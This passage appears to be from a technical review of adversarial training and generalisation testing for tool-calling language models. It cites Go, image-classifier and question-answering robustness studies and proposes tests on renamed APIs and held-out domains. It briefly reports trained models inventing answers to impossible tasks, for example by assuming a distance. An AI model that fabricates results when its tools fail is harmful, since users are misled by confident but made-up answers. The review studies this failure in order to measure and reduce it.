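| Before training | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Only unclear requests improve | 2 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Half the schema errors have the same cause | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| The model also becomes too ready to call tools | 2 | 10 | 14 | 26 |

A developer who tests only on the adversary's requests can't distinguish the last three rows, because errors on unclear requests fall by 80% in all three. Total errors fall by between 13% and 40%, depending on the row.

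Even a perfect version of this adversary would leave 20% of tasks failing unless some of its benefit carried over. Perfecting its rewrites would gain 2 points, while letting it change schemas too would gain 5, even if that removed only half of the schema errors. Sorting about a hundred real failures by cause is therefore worthwhile before deciding what the adversary may change.

### Reasons to expect some transfer

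The case in the third row of the table is realistic because different errors often have a common cause. A model that pays little attention to tool descriptions will misinterpret vague requests and also misuse unfamiliar parameters. If training on hard requests makes it attend to the descriptions, both kinds of error should become less frequent.

An adversary may also widen the training data's coverage by producing combinations that annotators rarely write, so fewer deployed tasks would differ greatly from anything in training. This benefit would come mostly from variety, which random variation also supplies. The adversary adds something only if it finds useful inputs that random variation would miss.

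*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that language models can transfer skills from an adversarial game to other tasks. The researchers had a single model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. The winner earned +1 and the loser −1, and both sides' moves trained the same weights. After 400 training steps, they tested the model on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting models on 25,000 games that a larger model had played. The table gives average scores in percent.

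| Starting model | Before | Imitating the larger model's games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The games contain no benchmark questions, so the benchmarks test transfer to new domains. Self-play had a higher average score than imitation for every model. Using more games added little for the 4B model, which scored 43.4% after training on poker alone and 1.1 points more after training on all three games.

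Only the base models, which have had little or no training to follow instructions, made large gains. The two models that already had this training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. The base models probably learned, in part, to work through a problem and finish with a usable answer. The game results also suggest this. Across six different games, the 4B base model won 18.7% of matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash before self-play and 59.5% after it, but an instruction-tuned model without self-play won 57.6%. Developers normally train tool-calling models from instruction-tuned ones, so the smaller gains are a better guide to what they can expect.

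Liu and colleagues also looked for habits of reasoning shared between games and mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The similar rates of case-by-case work fit the idea of a common skill, but working through cases is a normal way to do mathematics, and a model that writes longer solutions will do more of it anyway.

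Liu and colleagues' evidence that the opponent must keep improving is less convincing. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, produced smaller gains on the reasoning benchmarks than self-play did. The model's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, which they read as exploitation of a fixed strategy, but the win rate would also rise if the model were simply getting better at playing. In self-play, the model won 51% to 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, which is about what a model that had stopped improving would score.

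In SPIRAL, as in adversarial training for tool calls, a language model learns by reinforcement over several turns, and a program decides who won. But the rules of a game also guarantee that the result is correct, whereas an adversary that writes requests can make the reference answer wrong. SPIRAL's benchmarks also measured reasoning rather than the choice of tools or arguments. Tool-R0 brought self-play to tool calling in 2026, and most of its gain did not depend on training the adversary.

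### Overfitting to one opponent

A model that trains with only one adversary may adapt to that adversary's particular behavior. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of this problem, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of players in simple grid games. They repeated each experiment with different random seeds, then paired players from different runs. Because the runs differed only in their seeds, any drop in score had to come from playing with an unfamiliar partner.

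The drop was large in laser tag, where a player scores by hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest map, players from the same run scored a combined 30.4 points, while players from different runs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, the combined score fell from 20.2 to 5.7, a loss of 72%. There was almost no loss in two other games, one about collecting apples and one about finding a path, presumably because those players could succeed without adapting to each other.

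Training each player against a mixture of opponents, from random to well-trained, cut the laser-tag losses to between 5.5% and 15%. On two of the three maps, players from the same run scored slightly less than before, but the improvement with unfamiliar players outweighs that drop.

A developer could run the same test on tool calls with few resources by training three adversaries and three tool-calling models in separate pairs, then testing each model on the other two adversaries' requests. The drop in performance might well be smaller than in laser tag, because a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge and the laser tag players started with none. Laser tag also isn't zero-sum, and the study's measure counts both players' points, so the study shows failure to cope with a new partner more than weakness against a hostile one.

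Training only against the latest opponent can also lead to cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always switches to the best reply to the last move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The only stable strategy is to play each move a third of the time. With tool calls, an adversary that leaves out details could train the model to ask questions. The next adversary could then win with complete requests, about which the model asks needless questions, and training on those could make the model guess again when details are missing.

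Lanctot and colleagues explain that training against a mix that includes old opponents prevents this. ARLAS trains this way, but its results on AgentDojo leave it unclear whether doing so helps transfer.

### Go programs that still lose

The board game Go is a useful test because it meets two of the guarantee's assumptions. The adversary can play any legal move, so it can reach every position that could arise in a real game. The rules determine who won, so every label is correct. If adversarial training still fails, the cause must be the search or what the program learns from it.

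*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had found a "cyclic" attack, in which a weak opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. Human amateurs easily learn to avoid this attack. KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that show the attack. Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and then ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the updated KataGo.

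The table shows how new adversaries did against the defended programs. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's look-ahead search, and about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Its training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | New, with a non-cyclic trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
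| Nine rounds | Continued from round eight | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds | The same one | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |

The defence worked against known attacks. Each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and the final one also beat all the earlier adversaries. Cycling was therefore not the problem, probably because the training data included games from every previous round.

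KataGo did not learn the cause of its losses. The adversaries in all nine rounds used versions of the same trap, varying the size of the ring and the groups of stones inside it. These differences are slight to a person, who would find no version harder to avoid than another, but each version was a new problem for KataGo. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either, since a program built on a vision transformer lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attack.

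Tseng and colleagues believe that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work, but finding attacks takes a lot of compute. In their nine rounds, they used 18 times as much compute to train the adversaries as to train KataGo against them. A tool-calling experiment with two rounds of about 5,000 rewrites each is a very small search by comparison.

GPT-Red's success against OpenAI's earlier models suggests that language models have a similar problem. The Go result is a serious warning about malicious instructions in tool results, because a real attacker can keep searching for weaknesses. It matters less for sincere requests, because ordinary users don't search for weaknesses, and a flaw that only a trained adversary can find may rarely affect them. But requests and APIs vary in many more ways than Go positions, so a developer can't assume that a tool-calling model's search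 has come as close to complete as KataGo's.

### Image classifiers and unforeseen attacks

The Go results cover new versions of one attack, but Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested entirely different kinds of attack in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 image classifiers, each against one of eight types of distortion, and tested them on the others. The usual training attacks change pixel values, with a limit on either the change to any single pixel (L∞) or the total change across the image (L2). The unforeseen attacks included warping, artificial snow and fog, and changes to the compressed form of the image.

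A classifier's score is its accuracy under an attack divided by the best accuracy reached through training against that attack, multiplied by 100. The table shows how scores change with training against increasingly strong L∞ distortions. The last column gives the average score across six attacks that the classifier did not see in training.

| Strength of L∞ training | Accuracy on clean images, % | Score against L∞ | Score against unforeseen attacks |
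|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

At first, robustness to the training attack and robustness to unforeseen attacks improve together. From strength 8 to 16, the score against the training attack rises by another 6.5 points, while the score against unforeseen attacks falls by 4.7. A developer who chose the classifier with the best score against the training attack would pick strength 16 and lose some of the transfer gained at lower strengths. The same could happen with tool calls if a developer used the adversary's falling success rate to decide when to stop training.

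L2 training transferred better and reached 50.7 against unforeseen attacks. With the untrained classifier as the baseline, the transfer ratio is roughly (50.7 − 14.0) ÷ (100 − 14.0) = 0.43. Training against one attack thus transferred substantially, giving a little over two fifths of the benefit of training against each unforeseen attack directly. The gains extended to warping and snow, which look nothing like small pixel changes, but not to fog.

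Kang and colleagues trained classifiers against two attacks, L∞ and L2, using whichever did more damage to each image. Adding the second attack doubled the compute but raised the score only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random edits to images and uses no adversary, raised a standard classifier's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training raised the score more, but training against the L2 attack lowered accuracy on clean images by about 10 points.

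Training against one type of attack can also make a model less robust to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a companion study by the same group, found that training against strong warping lowered accuracy against all four other attack types it tested. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives a mathematical reason. It proves that in a simple classification task with one especially informative feature, a model can hardly be robust to both small noise and an attacker who moves that feature elsewhere. A model that relies on the feature can resist the noise but fails when the feature moves, while a model that ignores the places where the feature might appear can handle the move but is vulnerable to the noise.

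A similar conflict could arise with tool calls. A model that relies on tool names will handle vague descriptions well and renamed tools badly. But the conflict is probably less severe, since a language model can use the name and the description together. The attacks also differ, because an image attacker uses the classifier's gradients to find changes that mean nothing to a person, while an adversary that rewrites requests produces ordinary sentences. The comparison is most useful for its warning about stopping rules and for showing that transfer between unlike problems can be partial.

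### Questions written to fool a model

Question answering is the closest of these older cases to tool use. People write questions in ordinary language to defeat the model, and the model then trains on those questions and their reference answers. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on whether such questions make better training data.

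The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved. All the groups saw the same short Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each and earned base pay of $0.75. The first two groups also earned $0.15 for every question their model got wrong. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers threw out all the work of anyone with too many bad questions.

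The researchers then built training sets with the same number of questions for each passage. They made two sets from the questions written by the group that faced BERT. One contained only questions that had fooled it, and the other was a random sample of all the group's questions. A third set came from the workers who had no model to fool. The researchers fine-tuned three models on each set and repeated every run ten times.

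Models trained on adversarial data usually scored higher on other researchers' adversarial questions than models trained on standard data. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored 6 to 10 points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on standard questions. The results were quite different on 12 other datasets from a range of domains. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged across these datasets.

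| Model trained | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random selection from the same workers | Workers with no model to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Training on standard questions gave the best average score for every model. Training on only the successful attacks did the most harm. For all three models, it led to lower scores on each of the 12 datasets than training on a random selection of questions from the same workers. However, adversarial questions did clearly better than standard ones on DROP, which other researchers had also built adversarially.

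The mix of questions partly explains this. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked fewer of them. In test sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. In a sample, more of the adversarial questions also needed arithmetic. Training on adversarial questions therefore provides extra examples of arithmetic, which are useful for DROP, but too few everyday questions. Wrong reference answers may also have contributed.

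Adding 23,100 ordinary examples to each training set narrowed the gap. RoBERTa then averaged 47.0 when trained on the random selection of adversarial questions and 47.7 when trained on standard questions, but still only 42.2 when trained on the questions that had fooled BERT. Keeping ordinary tasks in the training set therefore looks necessary but may not be enough. A developer could also keep some of the valid requests that the tool-calling model answered correctly, especially for supervised fine-tuning.

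These models were small by current standards, people wrote the questions, and there was only one round, so the size of the losses may not carry over to tool calls. An adversary that trains against an improving model could also move on to new weaknesses, which the crowdworkers couldn't do. But it has the same incentive as they did to neglect whatever the model does well. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit, so that the mix of questions changes less. Guo and colleagues' adversary already works that way, but the mix in their training set can still change, because the tool-calling model will fail on some kinds of seed much more often than others.

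## Testing on new and changed APIs

Guo et al. and Acikgoz et al. used public benchmarks in which some tools differ from a training tool only in name, while others do something no training tool did. A single overall score doesn't show how well the model handles each kind. It is more informative to change an API in a known way and compare the model's scores before and after.

### Six degrees of novelty

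Suppose a model has trained with two tools from a restaurant-booking service. `free_times(restaurant, day)` lists the times when a table is free, and `book_table(restaurant, day, time, party_size)` makes a booking. The table lists six ways to change these tools, starting with the smallest change.

| Change | Example | What a pass shows | Shortcut that could also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed tool | `book_table` becomes `reserve_seats` | The model takes the name from the prompt, not from memory | Recognising the synonym, or picking the only tool with a `party_size` |
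| Changed parameter format | `time="19:00"` becomes `time=1140`, in minutes after midnight | The model follows the schema for each value | Copying a sample value, or retrying after an error message that gives the format |
| Familiar name, new behaviour | `book_table` now only joins a waiting list, and `reserve_seats` makes the booking | The description counts for more than the name | Preferring whichever name is unfamiliar |
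| New tool, familiar function | Another company's `create_reservation(venue_id, start, covers)` | The model can do a familiar job through an unfamiliar interface | Using an old tool that still works |
| New function | `predict_wait(restaurant, day, time)` estimates the queue for people without a booking | The model can work out from a description when a tool is useful | Calling every new tool, or knowing the API from pretraining |
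| Reversed dependency | `book_table` now comes first and returns a booking number, which `free_times` needs | The model plans from each tool's inputs and outputs | Trying tools in turn until one works |

Control tasks can rule out most of the shortcuts a model could use to pass tests on new and changed APIs. For a renamed tool, the tester can use a random string as the name and add a second tool with the same parameters, such as one that cancels bookings. When a familiar name has a new meaning, half the tasks should keep the old one, so that `book_table` still books a table and `reserve_seats` adds the customer to a waiting list. A model that always picks the unfamiliar name will fail those tasks. Tests of a new function should include some tasks where the function is useless. For a reversed dependency, it helps to count failed calls and keep the missing step out of error messages.

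The order reflects how much changes, which doesn't reliably predict difficulty. A familiar name with a new meaning can cause more errors than a random string, because the name's old meaning can mislead the model.

### Checking for overlap between training and test tools

A tool that looks new may closely resemble one in the training data. Before claiming that a model can use unseen APIs, a developer should compare every test tool with every tool in the seed data, the adversary's tasks and any earlier fine-tuning data.

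Tool names are the easiest to compare. A program can split each name at underscores and capital letters and compare the words, which matches `book_table` with `BookTable` but misses `reserve_seats`. Comparing schemas would catch `reserve_seats`, because this method ignores the tool's name and uses the number of parameters, their names and types, and which are required. Simple schemas produce many false matches, though, because many unrelated tools take a single string.

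It is harder to compare what two tools do. If both tools can run, a program can give them the same inputs and check whether the outputs agree. Otherwise the comparison has to rely on their descriptions. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned each tool's documentation into an embedding and used the similarity scores to sort the tools in the ToolHop benchmark into low, medium and high similarity groups. A tool that extracts the first letter of a string and one that returns a random word with a given beginning scored 0.56, which put the pair in the low group. A pair they describe as nearly synonymous scored 0.86.

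About a third of the tools fell in each group. So even a benchmark that Gao and colleagues treat as outside the training domain contained many tools that closely resembled training tools, although the exact share depends on where they set the cut-offs. They called a question unfamiliar if it needed at least one tool from the low group. This rule is sensible because one tool the model can't use is enough to spoil the answer.

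An embedding score alone isn't enough to judge how similar two tools are. `create_reservation` and `cancel_reservation` have very similar descriptions but opposite effects, so a person should read some of the pairs near each cut-off. Reporting results by group is also better than deleting the similar tools. A gain only in the high-similarity group is weak evidence of transfer, while a gain of similar size in all three groups is much stronger evidence.

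None of these checks covers pretraining. A base model's pretraining data may include the documentation of a popular public API, and usually nobody outside the company that trained the model can find out. Invented tools avoid this problem. If the test has to use public ones, the same model's score before adversarial training shows how well it could already use them.

### The OpenAgent experiments

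In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes to a small set of tools. Their test setting, OpenAgent, has 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. Random strings replace the real names and phone numbers, so a model can't answer from memory. The main lookups work in only one direction: from name to coordinates, from coordinates to phone number, and from phone number to name. Finding the phone number of a named place therefore takes two calls. Other tools calculate distances and ticket prices.

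Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks that need between one and six steps. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning on correct runs and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right answer in the right format. The 880 test tasks involve different places. With the tools unchanged, the fine-tuned model solved 82.3% of the test tasks and the reinforcement-learning model solved 91.4%.

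The table shows how changes to the tools affected scores. For changes to a single tool, the figures are from changing the one that returns adult ticket prices. Each score covers all 880 tasks, including those that never need the changed tool, so the loss on tasks that do need it is larger than it appears.

| Change | Untrained, % | Fine-tuned, % | Reinforcement learning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
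| Keyword `args` in every call becomes `arguments` | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Tool's name replaced by a synonym | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| "1" inserted into the tool's name | 29.2 | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Tool's name replaced by a random string | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Familiar name, but the description forbids the old use | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Tool returns a tenth of the full price instead of half | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
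| Lookups run in the opposite direction | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

When names were replaced with random ones, the model trained with reinforcement learning lost 0.3 to 12.2 points, depending on the tool, while the fine-tuned model lost 13.9 to 22.0. Lv and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the model depend on the names it saw in training, whereas reinforcement learning penalises calls that don't work, which leads the model to use the descriptions.

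A small change to a tool's name could lower the model's score more than a large one. Changing `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 15 points, while changing it to `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` lowered it by less than 4. After the small change, 17% of the model's calls were invalid, compared with 5% after the large one. The model was probably writing the old name, which the new one closely resembles. Similar small changes to the names of two other tools each lowered the score by less than a point, so a renaming test should cover several tools.

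Of the changes to a single tool, keeping a familiar name but changing what the tool did hurt performance most. In this test, the prompt still listed `get_adult_cost_by_name` but described it as calculating service fees, and a new tool returned the ticket price. Lv and colleagues changed each of three tools in separate tests, and in every one the fine-tuned model called the forbidden tool at least three times as often as the reinforcement-learning model.

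The fine-tuned model's results on this test were mixed, although the paper describes it as becoming more brittle as training continues. It solved only 21.1% of tasks after 200 steps but recovered to 40.8% by step 800. The reinforcement-learning model's accuracy also rose during training, though less than it did with unchanged tools.

Changing the price rule tests whether a model uses the tool's current description in its arithmetic. The tool returns a discounted price, and the user asks for the full one. Lv and colleagues print a run in which the fine-tuned model correctly stated that the factor was now 0.1, but then gave 18.8 ÷ 0.1 as 94 instead of 188. The result of dividing by 0.2, the factor for child tickets in training, is 94.

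Both trained models did poorly when the lookups were reversed, so that a name gave a phone number, a phone number gave coordinates, and coordinates gave a name. Each kept only about 48% of its usual accuracy, while the untrained model kept 69%. Lv and colleagues found that both trained models often acted as though the old order still applied, even though the descriptions stated the new one. Their scores may be so close partly by luck, because the fine-tuned model had scored only 15.1% at step 600. But the reinforcement-learning model scored between 43% and 45% at its last three checkpoints, so longer training of the same kind would probably not have helped.

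### Changes to feedback, requests and domain

OpenAgent also changes what tools return, how users phrase requests and what the tasks are about. The first three rows below again use the adult-price tool.

| Change | Fine-tuned, % | Reinforcement learning, % |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns nothing | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Tool returns an error, and another tool would work | 45.7 | 54.3 |
| Tool returns an error that names the replacement | 48.9 | 88.5 |
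| User's wording is vague or colloquial | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| User adds a lot of irrelevant detail | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Tasks move from geography to medical services | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The reinforcement-learning model followed corrections well but was much worse at detecting failures without them. It lost less than 3 points when the error message named another tool, but 41 points when the tool returned nothing.

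The model trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the fine-tuned model when requests were changed. Adding irrelevant detail lowered its score by 30 points, compared with 7 for the fine-tuned model. So in these experiments, reinforcement learning generalised better to changes in tools and feedback, but not to changes in phrasing.

In the move to medical services, each of the 12 tools had an exact counterpart, such as `get_medical_facility_coords` for `search_map_coordinates`, and the dependencies between them stayed the same. The test is therefore closer to renaming every tool at once than to introducing a domain with its own rules and procedures.

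Both models did poorly on impossible tasks, where a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it. The fine-tuned model refused only 0.2% of the time and otherwise made up an answer. The reinforcement-learning model usually recognised the error but often answered anyway, in one case by assuming a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues blame a reward designed as if every task were solvable.

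One experiment tested whether the patterns depended on simulated tools by replacing the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and training both models again. The trends were the same, which is reassuring, although the experiment covered only one of the 12 tools.

### Training on perturbed examples

Lv and colleagues then tried to repair the fine-tuned model by replacing 30% of its training data with altered runs. They used three kinds:

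- In feedback data, a tool returns an unexpected message, such as a notice that another tool has replaced it, and the example shows the model recovering.
- In refusal data, a tool fails for good and the example ends with a refusal.
- In symbol data, another model rewrites the names and descriptions of tools.

This is closer to domain randomisation than to adversarial training, since no model earns a reward for finding alterations that cause failures.

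The next table shows results after 800 steps. The accuracy figures are percentage changes from the fine-tuned model's score with unchanged tools, so −50.4 means accuracy fell by about half, from 82.3% to 40.8%.

| Altered data | Familiar name, new behaviour | Error that names the replacement | Reversed dependencies, as labelled | Impossible tasks refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
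| Feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Refusal only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Symbols only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

With all three kinds of data, the loss from the misleading name almost disappeared, and the model refused nearly every impossible task. Lv and colleagues label the first column their perception tier, but it covers only the familiar-name test, not the other renaming tests or the changes to requests.

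Training on one type of failure mostly fixed only that type. Refusal is the clearest case, because neither symbol data nor feedback data raised it above 2.1%. A model trained on refusal data still lost 36.5% of its accuracy when a tool named its replacement. On that test, symbol data recovered 11.1 points and feedback data recovered 42.1, a transfer ratio of about 0.26.

The misleading name is a partial exception. Feedback data didn't change any names, but it still recovered 20.3 points in that case, more than half of the 35.5 that symbol data recovered. Perhaps any training example with an unexpected turn makes the model attend more to the prompt.

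The column for reversed dependencies probably contains the wrong results. In the detailed results, the fine-tuned model lost 51.8% of its accuracy when dependencies were reversed, not the 28.0% shown in the column. The column's figures for the untrained model and all four fine-tuned checkpoints exactly match the losses reported for the move to medical services. If the column does show those results, symbol data helped the model with a full set of renamed tools, which makes sense, but whether such data helps with reversed dependencies is unknown. The figures for named replacements don't match the detailed results either, where the losses range from 21% to 41%.

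Even the clear successes are less impressive as evidence of transfer. Lv and colleagues say they generated the alterations without knowing the specific variations in the test set. But the feedback data includes tools that name their replacement, and the refusal data consists of fatal errors with no alternative. The two tests use these same kinds of failure, so the model learned to handle new instances of failures it had been trained on.

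They also don't report how often the repaired model refuses tasks it could solve. It lost only 5.3% of its accuracy when an error named a replacement, so it had not learned to refuse after every error. A developer using refusal data should still measure wrong refusals directly, on tasks where a tool fails once and then works, or where another tool can do the same job.

### Random names and reworded descriptions

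In *AdaReasoner*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the idea behind symbol data more aggressively. They trained models to answer questions about images using tools that find objects, draw paths and read text. In the training data, they replaced the names of tools and parameters with random strings, so that `GetWeather` might become `Func_X7a2`. They also had another model reword each tool's description while keeping its meaning. The model in training can then choose a tool only by reading its description.

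The model learns first by imitating example runs and then by reinforcement learning. To test the method, Song and colleagues changed all the tool definitions but kept the functions, so each tool was new but its function was familiar. The table gives scores in percent for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Planning a route on a grid | Jigsaw puzzles | Questions about web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
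| None | 28.1 | 45.7 | 67.5 |
| Fixed definitions in both stages | 28.0 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| Random in the first stage only | 47.3 | 90.6 | 69.1 |
| Random in both stages | 78.9 | 83.5 | 70.9 |

Training with fixed tool definitions did not improve route planning when the model was tested with changed definitions. Randomising the definitions in both training stages nearly tripled the score. More randomisation isn't always better, though, since jigsaw puzzle scores improved more when the definitions were random in only the first stage.

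The experiment tests new definitions much better than new tasks. Song and colleagues also present route planning and web pages as unseen tasks because the example runs covered only jigsaws, but reinforcement learning used data from all three.

Other tool-using models also scored lower when given unfamiliar tool definitions. On a test of finding small details in photographs, DeepEyes scored 67.5%, compared with 90.1% with its original definition, and PixelReasoner scored 53.4%, compared with 84.3%. Other changes in the test set-up may explain some of these drops of 23 and 31 points. Still, their size suggests that a score with familiar definitions can greatly overstate how well a model uses the same function when it is defined differently.

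In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues trained a model without A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path, and offered A* as a tool only at test time. About 94% of the calls to A* succeeded. Accuracy at finding a route rose from 44.8% to 62.3%, which suggests that the model could learn the tool's purpose from its description.

But accuracy at checking whether a given route was safe fell from 94.2% to 80.0%, because the model also called A* for this task, where it didn't help. A second version, trained on examples of noticing and correcting mistakes, fell from 84.3% to 55.2% at finding routes when it was given the tool. Testing only the first model, and only on finding routes, would have shown a clear success. After reinforcement learning with A*, when the tool was no longer new to it, the first model used A* for finding routes but not for checking them, and scored above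 96% on both tasks.

Instead of renaming tools at random, an adversary could choose the names, for example by searching for ones that make the model pick the wrong tool. Renaming tools is less likely than rewriting requests to make the reference answers wrong, because a program that renames `book_table` can also rename it in the reference call. Reworded descriptions would still need checking, since a small change in wording can change what the description says a tool does.

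### Trial calls before the real task

Training with random tool names teaches a model to read descriptions, but a description can be vague or out of date. Gao and colleagues' method, ToolMaster, trains a model to try tools out before answering. For example, before answering a question about people's names, the model calls `extract_first_name` on one name to see what it returns. The model learns this first by imitating a larger model's runs, then through reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer.

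Gao and colleagues trained on one collection of tools and tested on two others. TMDB contains questions about films that require a public API with more than 50 endpoints (separate functions). ToolHop has over 3,000 tools, and its questions require several calls in sequence. The table gives scores in percent, with a dash where they report no result.

| Method | TMDB, Qwen2.5-7B | ToolHop, Qwen2.5-7B | TMDB, Qwen3-8B | ToolHop, Qwen3-8B |
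|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.0 | 16.7 | 79.0 | 38.6 |
| Imitating successful runs | 65.0 | 27.4 | 70.0 | 43.7 |
| ToolRL (reinforcement learning) | 67.0 | 32.5 | – | – |
| FTRL (reinforcement learning) | 56.0 | 29.1 | 81.0 | 40.3 |
| ToolMaster | 86.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 45.0 |

On the older model, every other kind of training lowered the TMDB score, while ToolMaster raised it by 17 points. On the newer model, ToolMaster led the best alternative by only 1.0 point on TMDB and 1.3 on ToolHop. All the TMDB scores are whole percentages, which fits a test of about 100 questions, and a 1-point gap on so few questions is weak evidence of a real difference. The lead may have been smaller because the newer model could already recover from a bad call.

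The benefit of the trial calls is less certain than the overall gain. Gao and colleagues trained a version without them, which scored 61.5% on tools from the training collection, compared with 66.4% for the full ToolMaster method. ToolMaster also did better on ToolHop, especially on questions with an unfamiliar tool, but they show this comparison only in charts. The version without trial calls tended to choose tools similar to those in training, while ToolMaster used tools from all three similarity groups about equally.

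Trial calls also change what a test of unseen APIs measures. The model may have used the tool twice before it makes the call the task requires, so a good score shows that it can learn an API during the task. This ability may be just as useful in deployment, but a fair comparison should give every model the same number of calls. ToolMaster averaged 5.8 calls per task on the training collection's benchmark, while ToolRL averaged 3.6.

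Some tools are unsafe to try. Trying `predict_wait` takes a little time, but trying `book_table` reserves a real table, and trying a refund tool moves real money. Gao and colleagues recommend strict safeguards or a sandbox for tools that change data. A developer could also allow trials only for tools that read data, but the model would then get no practice with the tools where mistakes are hardest to undo.

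## Testing on new domains and new kinds of failure

A model trained only on restaurant bookings faces a new domain when it handles requests for a mobile phone company, which has its own records, rules and procedures. It faces a new kind of failure in the same domain if `book_table` times out during a restaurant booking and the model needs a response it was not trained to give.

When a test changes both at once, a poor score has two possible causes. Four sets of test tasks can separate them:

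| | Failure practised in training | Failure left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| **Restaurant (in training)** | A vague request for a table | `book_table` times out |
| **Phone company (left out)** | A vague request to change a data plan | The tool that changes the plan times out |

Low scores along the bottom row suggest that the model struggles with the new domain, and low scores down the right-hand column suggest that it struggles with the new kind of failure. A model that scores low only in the bottom right-hand corner can handle either change alone but not both together. A single overall score would not show this.

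### Leaving out one domain

The procedure below leaves out banking.

1. Set the banking test tasks aside before any training.
2. Remove banking from everything that shapes the training, including the seed data, the adversary's prompt, the judge's examples and the scores that decide when to stop.
3. Train one model on the remaining domains.
4. Train a second model from the same starting weights with banking included. Keep the total number of tasks and training steps the same, and use banking tasks that aren't in the test.
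5. Test the starting model and both trained models on the banking tasks, with the same company policy and the same simulated customer.
6. Calculate the transfer ratio, then repeat the procedure with each of the other domains left out.

With the four domains of τ³-Bench, this takes five training runs: one for each domain, plus one on all four that can serve as the second model in every comparison. Using three random seeds would raise the total to 15. The training tasks have to come from outside the benchmark, which has barely enough tasks for testing.

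An adversary that invents tasks can undo the second step by writing a banking task without being asked to. A program should therefore search the adversary's output for the left-out domain's vocabulary, and a person should read a sample of the tasks that the search doesn't flag.

Some test domains also differ more from the training domains than others. Retail and airline tasks both mostly involve identifying the customer, checking whether a rule allows the change and editing a record. Telecom tasks involve finding a fault with the customer's help, so leaving telecom out of training is a harder test than leaving out airlines. OpenAgent's medical tasks are barely a new domain, because little but the names changed.

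### Leaving out one kind of failure

The steps are the same for a kind of failure, except that the domain, tools and requests stay fixed. The difficulty is deciding where one kind of failure ends and the next begins. Grouping failures by the correct response works better than grouping them by error message:

| Correct response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Repeat the call | A lookup times out, or the server reports an internal error |
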